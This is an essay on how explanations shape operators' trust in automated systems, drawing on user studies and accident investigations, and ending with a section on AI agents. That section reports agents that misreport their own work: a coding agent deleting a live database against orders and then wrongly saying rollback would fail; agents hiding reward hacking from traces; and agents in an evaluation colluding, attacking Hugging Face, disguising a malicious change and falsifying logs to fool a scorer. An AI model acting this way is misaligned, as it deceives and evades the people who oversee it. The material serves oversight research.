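People with AI experience followed text explanations in 36.9% of these cases when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. They told the two kinds of case apart somewhat better, but missed about half of the chances to correct their own mistakes. They did worst with bar charts, switching more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). This analysis was unplanned, and dividing participants by format and experience leaves small groups, so these percentages may not hold in another sample.

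One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the option that did not fit the data. Of the participants who were shown this explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. This was the easiest case in the study, and the AI always agreed with the participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read further. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This saves time when both are right, but when both are wrong, a flaw in the explanation may be the operator's only warning, and operators are least likely to read the explanation when the system agrees with them.

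*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking study in which 208 people saw claims with an AI's verdicts, half of which were wrong, and could open two source documents with a click to check them. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

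These differences were not significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. But with about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed an increase of several percentage points.

Participants who received explanations checked less. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Participants' comments suggest that they turned to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. Checking this way is efficient if bad explanations are easy to recognize, but a fluent false explanation would give participants no reason to open the documents.

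The rate of checking was also unusually high. In earlier studies, people clicked links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. The link itself may reassure those who don't click. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

### Whether people can check the claim

When a car that drove well gave false explanations, viewers in the driving experiment lost confidence in it. The exam participants, however, accepted about half of the wrong answers, even with a page of reasoning to examine. One possible reason for the difference is that few people can check an integral as easily as they can see whether a pedestrian is crossing the road.

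Fok and Weld propose the related and more general theory that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a way through. With only that report, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. But a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through, and if the AI reports that there is none, no drawn path can confirm it.

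This check doesn't depend on how the AI found the path, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to single decisions. They accept that a faithful explanation may help people find faults in a system or predict how well it will handle new cases. An operator often needs help both to judge the current action and to decide whether to leave the system in control afterwards.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks, mostly from earlier papers on explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

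Comparisons within a single study are more convincing. Bansal and colleagues tested people on three tasks, one of which was reading book reviews, where people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, explaining its choice improved people's accuracy by 5% on this task but reduced it on the other two. They suggest that people learned to rely less on an AI whose mistakes were obvious, though they note that the tasks also differed in other ways.

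The exam study fits the theory less well. Participants who said they knew an answer immediately judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% with one. These groups are even smaller than the original ones, so the improvement may not be real. If it is, an explanation can help people judge an answer they cannot check, perhaps because they notice when the reasoning contradicts itself.

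Experts who know some answers but not others provide a closer test. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in teams. Each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams whose first answer was right switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

When the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases. The 1.7% figure leaves out most of these errors because it counts only teams that gave up a correct answer. The players resisted the AI only when they could check it. Following it otherwise was sensible in the game, because a wrong answer scored no worse than none, but for an operator, approving a wrong action may be worse than taking no action.

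The players also judged explanations partly by superficial features. They tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question better predicted whether the AI was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites similar findings that people often rely on how plausible an explanation looks. According to research cited in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), plausible advice from a person or a machine is especially likely to mislead people who lack prior knowledge.

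The ability to check therefore seems to matter, but it isn't enough. The people who missed the hidden instruction in the dropout study had it in front of them, and everyone in the fact-checking study could have opened both documents each time. People also need enough time and a reason to look. Viewers in the driving experiment had a reason because they heard conflicting messages about the same scene.

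Comparing the driving and exam studies can't settle the question because they differ too much. In the driving study, the car always acted correctly, and only its explanation was sometimes false. In the exam study, half the answers were wrong, and nobody recorded which statements in the explanations were false. One study measured confidence on a scale, while the other paid people for yes-or-no judgments.

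A direct test would give the same false explanation to people who can and cannot see the relevant facts. For example, viewers could hear "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" while a pedestrian crosses, with a lorry blocking the view for some of them. If trust depends on checking the explanation, it should fall only among those with a clear view. A third group with a clear view and a demanding second task would show how often people who could check do so. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

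Even an operator who tries to verify an explanation may have no independent way to do so. The remote supervisor of a delivery robot, for example, may have only the robot's own camera feed. If a dirty lens caused the robot's error, that feed may also make its explanation look correct.

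## Accidents in which operators did not know what the machine was doing

In the experiments, researchers knew which explanations were false because they had written them. Accident investigators have to work out afterwards what the machine did and what its operator knew, mostly from recorders and interviews. They seldom frame their findings in terms of explanation. After almost any accident with automation they can name something the operator did not know, so her ignorance alone doesn't show that an explanation failure contributed. Four questions make a stricter test:

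1. What did the machine do, and what caused it to do so?
2. What did the operator learn about this from displays, alarms, manuals and training?
3. Could she have received a true account in time to use it?
4. Would that account have changed the outcome?

The third question distinguishes explanation failures from sensing failures. If nothing in a car's data indicates a pedestrian, no display can report one. The fourth helps establish whether a failure contributed to the accident or only accompanied it. It is the hardest to answer because it requires judging what would have happened without the failure, and the best evidence is usually a similar event that ended differently.

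The test concerns causes. The American and Indonesian accident investigators cited below do not assign blame, which is a matter for the courts.

### What 737 MAX pilots knew about MCAS

Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to The Independent, the MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affects its aerodynamics. Its flight-control software included an anti-stall function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS could push the nose down automatically by changing the trim, the setting of the horizontal surface on the tail.

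The official account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Two sensors measured the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and their readings differed by about 21° during the take-off run. Just after lift-off, a device called a stick shaker warned of a stall, although the nose was fairly level and the speed fairly high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down repeatedly.

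The pilots' manuals and training included no information about MCAS, and the pilots had no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. Earlier 737s could display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. On the MAX, this message worked only if the aircraft had an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which this one lacked. A pilot who knew the message from an older 737 could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed.

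The crew did receive other messages, including one that the airspeed readings disagreed, so they started the checklist for unreliable airspeed. They had to compare the readings with a table while the aircraft was trimmed and steady, which was impossible while MCAS kept moving the trim. The captain's and first officer's airspeed readings also differed by only about 15 knots, below the checklist's 20-knot threshold for an unreliable reading. Like "No valid path found" in the delivery robot example, the airspeed message was true but did not help the crew decide what to do.

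The crew could have been given a true account in time. MCAS followed fixed rules that a paragraph in a manual could have described months earlier. The flight recorder also logged the 21° difference while the aircraft was still on the runway, so that information was already on board.

The best evidence that an explanation would have helped comes from the previous evening, when another crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. The sensor readings differed by the same amount, and the crew had the stall warning and the unexpected nose-down trim, but they reached Jakarta. They had no description of MCAS either, but an engineer had briefed them on the aircraft's recent faults and his replacement of the left sensor. KNKT thinks this briefing may have helped them identify the problem correctly at once. The cockpit recording from the accident flight contains no discussion of the earlier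 faults. Because the two crews also differed in other ways, this comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

The captain of flight 610 kept control for a time without knowing what was pushing the nose down. Each time MCAS did so, he trimmed the nose up again, and he could hold altitude while the trim stayed above 5 units. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning the repeated trimming. During the handover the trim was at 5.4 units. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and reduced it to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. As MCAS continued, the pull on the control column reached 103 pounds, and the aircraft still descended.

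KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, or he may have assumed that his colleague would see the need. An instruction to keep trimming the nose up would have helped, even though neither pilot could explain why it was needed.

Poor explanation was one of several problems. The newly installed left sensor was misaligned, and investigators could not confirm that the engineer had tested it successfully. The first officer's training records noted difficulty handling aircraft, and air traffic control distracted the crew with eight heading changes. Malaysiakini quotes the report's conclusion that the design and certification of MCAS did not adequately consider the likelihood of losing control. If the software had stopped acting when the two sensors disagreed, the pilots would not have needed an explanation in the air.

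KNKT came closer than the other investigators in these cases to naming an explanation failure. According to The Jakarta Post (2019), KNKT told victims' families that a lack of information on dealing with control-system failures was one of several causes.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The Lion Air findings do not settle the cause of this crash, because pilots had received more information by then. KNKT's appendices include a Boeing bulletin for the pilots' operations manual and an emergency directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration, both issued after the first crash. The second crash would point to an explanation failure if this information was incomplete or the crew had too little time to use it, but not if the aircraft had become too hard to control.

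### Patriot crews and the missile symbol

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Fox News reported, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

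The British loss has the fuller public record, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw the missile symbol coming directly at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have answered automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

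The symbol correctly showed how the computer had classified the aircraft, so the error was in the classification rather than the explanation. But it did not show the crew the reasons for that classification. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles available all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A message such as "matches general missile profile, no IFF reply" would have been accurate, and the computer was already using both facts.

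It is less certain that the message would have saved the Tornado. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that believes a missile is homing in on its own radar has good reason not to wait. The training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms, so the crew might have read "matches general missile profile" as confirmation.

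Information about the system's record might have helped more. Defense Science Board (2005), the public summary of a classified review for the Pentagon, reports nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 allied flights in 30 days. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,000 allied flights, but they were two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18%. The crew in March could not have known the final figures, but their commanders knew that many allied aircraft were flying.

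The crew also lacked a good picture of the surrounding airspace, which no explanation of the computer's reasoning could have supplied. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its normal links. It judged that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

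The Tornado's crew may have suffered a clearer explanation failure. Their IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the board found that certain power failures might not show in the cockpit. The navigator had checked that the switches were set correctly. An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the classification and the attack.

IFF equipment only answers queries, so it is barely an autonomous system, but the test still applies. The equipment stopped answering, apparently without warning the crew. A warning was feasible, since the head of RAF Strike Command recommended modifying the equipment to give one in every failure mode. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew could have used them only if they had known about the fault. A warning might still not have saved them, because the board found the instructions for such flights misleading.

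Neither inquiry treated the shootdowns mainly as explanation failures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British board listed contributory factors including the rules of engagement, airspace planning and a second set of IFF codes that the battery had not loaded. The Defense Science Board did list Patriot's displays among the system's shortcomings, along with its software and largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to all three and to training.

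### What the safety driver saw in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs how the system classified the pedestrian.

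| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
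| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although test operators said they met such people routinely.

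The operator saw none of these changes. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement. When the system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over if the danger was real. The system did not alert her when the pause began. The first sound came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from the woman.

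By the first three questions, this was an explanation failure, because the system depended on the operator to intervene but gave her no usable account of what it was doing. The fourth question is harder to answer because she was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked back up about one second before it.

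An alert could have drawn the operator's attention, but it would have had to come early. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of the pedestrian by braking as hard as possible from about two seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. If she had needed three seconds again, the alert would have had to sound about five seconds before impact.

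At that point the system did not predict a collision. It could have accurately reported an unknown object ahead, but alerts for every such object might have sounded so often on a city street that the operator learned to ignore them. An alert at the start of the braking pause would have sounded only just before she looked up.

Automatic braking would have been more useful than an explanation. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors,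 so the real system might have done worse.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators inadequately and failing to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor, and its analysis concerns attention and missing safeguards rather than explanations.

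The board also concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. This is strong evidence that inattention mattered more than the car's failure to explain what it was doing. But an attentive operator would still have had to judge whether the car was about to brake on its own. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the system had merely misclassified something, so someone watching the woman cross might have waited for the car to slow down. A display showing that the system was not predicting a collision with her would probably have made little difference to a distracted operator, but it could have helped an attentive one a great deal by shortening that wait.

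### The remote worker in Dallas

In 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi blocked a road near a gas explosion at a Dallas apartment complex. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says the taxi blocked the road for more than three minutes and a remote dispatcher delayed action by asking for an officer's identification.

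Witherite Law Group (2026) gives more detail, but it is a law firm campaigning on the issue, so it is not a neutral source. It says police body-camera footage shows the remote worker asking a deputy constable for his name, badge number and agency before acting to clear the road. The firm dates the explosion to 28 May 2025, but the year is probably wrong, because Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that Waymo added Dallas to its robotaxi service only in late February 2026.

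Witherite Law Group quotes a first-hand account by the deputy, Jonathan Banda. The empty car had stopped and was blocking more than half of the road, and he hoped it would move before other responders arrived. The door had no ordinary handle to open it, so he had to scan a QR code to lower the windows and speak to the remote worker. He eventually moved the car himself.

His account establishes what he faced, but not what the worker knew. The worker may have had a view of the emergency vehicles and a message explaining why the car had stopped, or only a camera image of a man at the window. Body-camera footage can record the worker's questions but not the worker's screen. The car's log and a recording of that screen could show what the worker knew, as could a detailed statement from Waymo or the worker. Without such evidence, nobody can yet answer the second question or classify the incident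 as an explanation failure.

A prompt and accurate account of the scene might have saved time if the worker did not know about the explosion. But if the worker already understood the emergency and had to follow an identity check, more information about the car would have changed nothing. Without such a check, a stranger could pose as an officer and take the car. Confirming an officer's identity faster would require a change in procedure rather than a better explanation.

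A slow data link is an unlikely cause. Waymo (2026) reports a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its US operations centres. It also says a specialised Event Response Team, based only in the US, is certified to coordinate with emergency services. It is not established whether the worker in Dallas belonged to this team.

An incident in Austin that March suggests that the procedure itself takes time. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that during the response to a mass shooting, an officer scanned the code on a Waymo blocking the way and got into the car about 30 seconds later. He then needed nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The officer was following the company's training guide for emergency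 responders, so even a rehearsed procedure can hold up a road for a minute or two.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that San Antonio's police and fire departments had training and quick-reference guidance on moving such vehicles, while Dallas officials were still working out their protocols. Lack of preparation could have contributed in Dallas, but the published details do not show that it did.

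### Trust after the accidents

The official reports contain more about how organisations changed their use of the machines than about how operators' trust changed, and changes in use do not show how trust changed.

Neither the Ministry of Defence nor the Defense Science Board summary records whether Patriot crews trusted the system less afterwards. Both say crews had been trained to trust it. The Defense Science Board considered the automatic design suitable for heavy missile attacks and judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Its recommendation of more operator control therefore concerned how crews should rely on the system when many friendly aircraft were flying. Distrusting every missile warning would have been a mistake, since most of the warnings that led to firing were correct.

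Uber stopped testing on public roads after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. It put a second operator back in each car, after cutting the number to one about five months before the crash. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. These changes made the company less reliant on one person's attention and the car less dependent on late human intervention. They do not show what operators thought of the car. Uber had employed 254 operators in Tempe but closed that operation in May 2018, so many of the people best able to describe how the crash affected their trust no longer supervised its cars.

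As evidence of complacency, the NTSB notes that the operator had completed the test route 73 times before the crash with the car driving itself, and it cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that seldom fails. Other operators had also stopped watching properly. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. Their behaviour shows overreliance but not necessarily high trust, since some may have been bored or thought that nobody would check.

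Banda's and the OECD's accounts of the Dallas incident describe the delay but do not establish that the remote worker's trust changed. One case of a blocked road is also little evidence of how the company's remote workers in general regard its cars.

After the Ethiopian crash, regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days. The grounding is evidence of regulators' judgement rather than pilots' trust, because pilots had no choice about whether to fly the aircraft. Before the first crash, pilots who knew only what was in their manuals could trust or distrust the aircraft as a whole, but they could not have had calibrated trust in MCAS because they did not know it existed.

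## Software agents that misreport their own actions

Investigators of the Lion Air and Tempe crashes could compare people's accounts with data the machines had recorded automatically. An engineer who supervises a language-model agent often gets both the work and the account of it from the same model. When the agent finishes a task, it reports what it changed and why, usually in clear, confident English.

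A model writes a report of its own actions the way it writes all its text, by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of what came before. It can do this without access to what caused those actions. If an engineer asks why it deleted a file, it can still give a plausible reason, because its training text contains many explanations of why people deleted files.

### Four records of one action

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The agent deletes the test instead, and all the remaining tests pass. The engineer has up to four records of what happened.

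| Record | What it might contain | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The command that deleted the test | What the agent did, if it could not alter the log | Why it did so |
| Reasoning trace | "The bug is hard to find. Without this test, everything passes." | That the model wrote this before it acted | Whether something it didn't write down also mattered |
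| Summary of the trace | "Looked for ways to make the tests pass" | What the summary's writer kept | What the full trace contained |
| Answer to "why did you do that?" | "The test was out of date" | That the model gives this answer when asked | Whether the reason played any part in the action |

A reasoning trace is stronger evidence when it contains something incriminating than when it does not. If an agent deletes a test and its trace already included a plan to do so, the idea came before the deletion. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a real case in which an OpenAI agent's trace showed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. A trace with no such plan proves less, because the model may have deleted the test without writing out the real reason.

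Developers often show users only a summary of an agent's trace, and even careful summaries lose information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others and marked the places where they were unsure what the original meant.

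When an engineer asks an agent why it took an action, its answer is the weakest evidence of the cause, because the agent writes it after the event and the wording of the question can influence it. But if the answer also makes claims about files or data, the engineer can check those claims against the log or the files.

### False accounts of damage and changes

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was posting online about an application he was building with an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not recover the data. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive publicly called the deletion unacceptable.

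The agent's statement made the damage sound worse than it was. If Lemkin had relied on it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked. Lemkin could test its claim about the rollback by trying one, but he could not test the panic claim that way. People who delete the wrong thing often say they panicked, so a language model may well produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic affected what it did. The details come largely from Lemkin's posts, and a single case does not show how often agents give false accounts of damage.

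Agents can also misdescribe their work to people other than their operator. Wijk and colleagues found that, in the July 2026 attack, an agent submitted a malicious change to the code of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the title and description, the agent presented the change as temporary diagnostics. A reviewer who read only the description would have had no reason to look further. Wijk and colleagues list this among the strongest known signs that agents tried to avoid human notice, but they consider even the clearest examples relatively weak.

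### Testing whether a trace is faithful

Researchers can test a trace without knowing everything that happens inside the model. They change one input that affects the answer and see whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
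4. Count how many of the traces in these cases mention the hint.

Some switches would have happened without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose 60 answers switch to C with the hint, and 6 switch to C when the same questions are asked again without it. The hint then accounts for about 54 of the switches. If the model reports using the hint in 18 traces, it has reported the cause of about a third of the switches the hint produced.

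*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced a test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Both models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to.

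Later models are trained to write long reasoning traces before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. One kind of hint was a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. A supervisor would want to know this, but Claude acknowledged the hint in only 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

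Researchers trained models on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces.

These percentages describe models from early 2025, so an engineer should not apply them to the agent she uses now. A model can also easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. But an agent that works for hours on a complicated task may have to write out its plans to keep track of them, which gives a reader more to find.

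The hint test checks only for a cause that the researchers already know, as does the test in which researchers plant words in a text classifier's training data. A model that always mentions the professor's note may still leave out other influences.

Training can also make traces less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and others (2025), who found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Its traces may then look cleaner even though it still cheats.

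### A newer model that is harder to monitor

Developers use programs to search traces for signs of misbehaviour, because agents write far more than people can read. Monitorability is how well such a search works. A trace doesn't have to be fully faithful to be monitorable, since it can leave out many influences on an action and still reveal that the agent is about to break a rule.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most trace and answer lengths.

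OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

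A model that misbehaves less often can still leave its supervisors with more undetected misbehaviour. Suppose an older model breaks a rule in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and its traces reveal nine of those violations. A newer model breaks a rule in only five, but its traces reveal three. Total violations have halved, but undetected violations have doubled from one to two. OpenAI's statement does not show whether this has happened with Astra.

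According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in 2025, before the decline, that called trace monitoring valuable but warned that it was "fragile".

Some outside researchers worry more about later models than about Astra. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same network layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it writes any text. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. Their concern was not necessarily that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. No test of Astra could confirm their forecast about the industry.

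### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Investigators were able to learn a lot about the attack on Hugging Face because they had the traces. It happened during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 did so, and about 700 joined the attack.

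Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. Almost all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators worked from about 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained an agent's actions and its raw reasoning trace. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test whether changing an input would have changed that model's actions.

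To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to a specific action and six more to an agent, but could not trace the last one. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, covered about 30%. Until they received the larger set, the investigators did not know that agents had falsified some records.

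Both organisations report that impossible tasks were a large part of why the agents attacked. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on whether the agents' traces were faithful. It doesn't show how much of this pattern was due to the difficulty itself and how much to the longer time agents spent on hard tasks.

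The reports differ on what the agents were after. Fortune reported in July 2026 that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

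Wijk and colleagues base this partly on the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, so most expressed both. The disagreement is about which motive was primary, and the evidence for that is weaker. An AI program judged that the primary motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

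Wijk and colleagues could not read the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it made errors they did not notice for some time. They saw no specific case of deception in its analysis but are not confident that they would have detected one. They say they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about an incident simple enough for people to investigate by hand.

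The investigators had a problem similar to the engineer's, because they relied on a model's account of what agents had done, and about 5% of those agents ran on the same model. They reduced the risk by reading selected passages and checking results against the original messages.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents had altered. In one, a command that should have printed the word "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents' traces show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and that they were looking for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such scorer. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones.

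In these transcripts, agents falsified some of the actions in their logs and described the plan to do so in their reasoning. A search of the transcripts found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning. Engineers would normally trust a log of actions over a model's description of its reasoning. A log is therefore good evidence only if the agent cannot access the program that writes it.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say the agents altered outputs in the transcripts the investigators received. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. The investigators' report does not resolve the point, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

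The first of the four questions used for accidents, what the machine did and why, has a fairly full answer here. The third is whether operators could have had a true account in time. Many agents wrote in their traces that the attack was outside their task, but only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did. Agents began using the message board on 8 July, but OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to the attack until 19 July. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer in its products but was not using it on these tests. It later ran the reviewer on some of the transcripts and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

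### What investigators of agent incidents need

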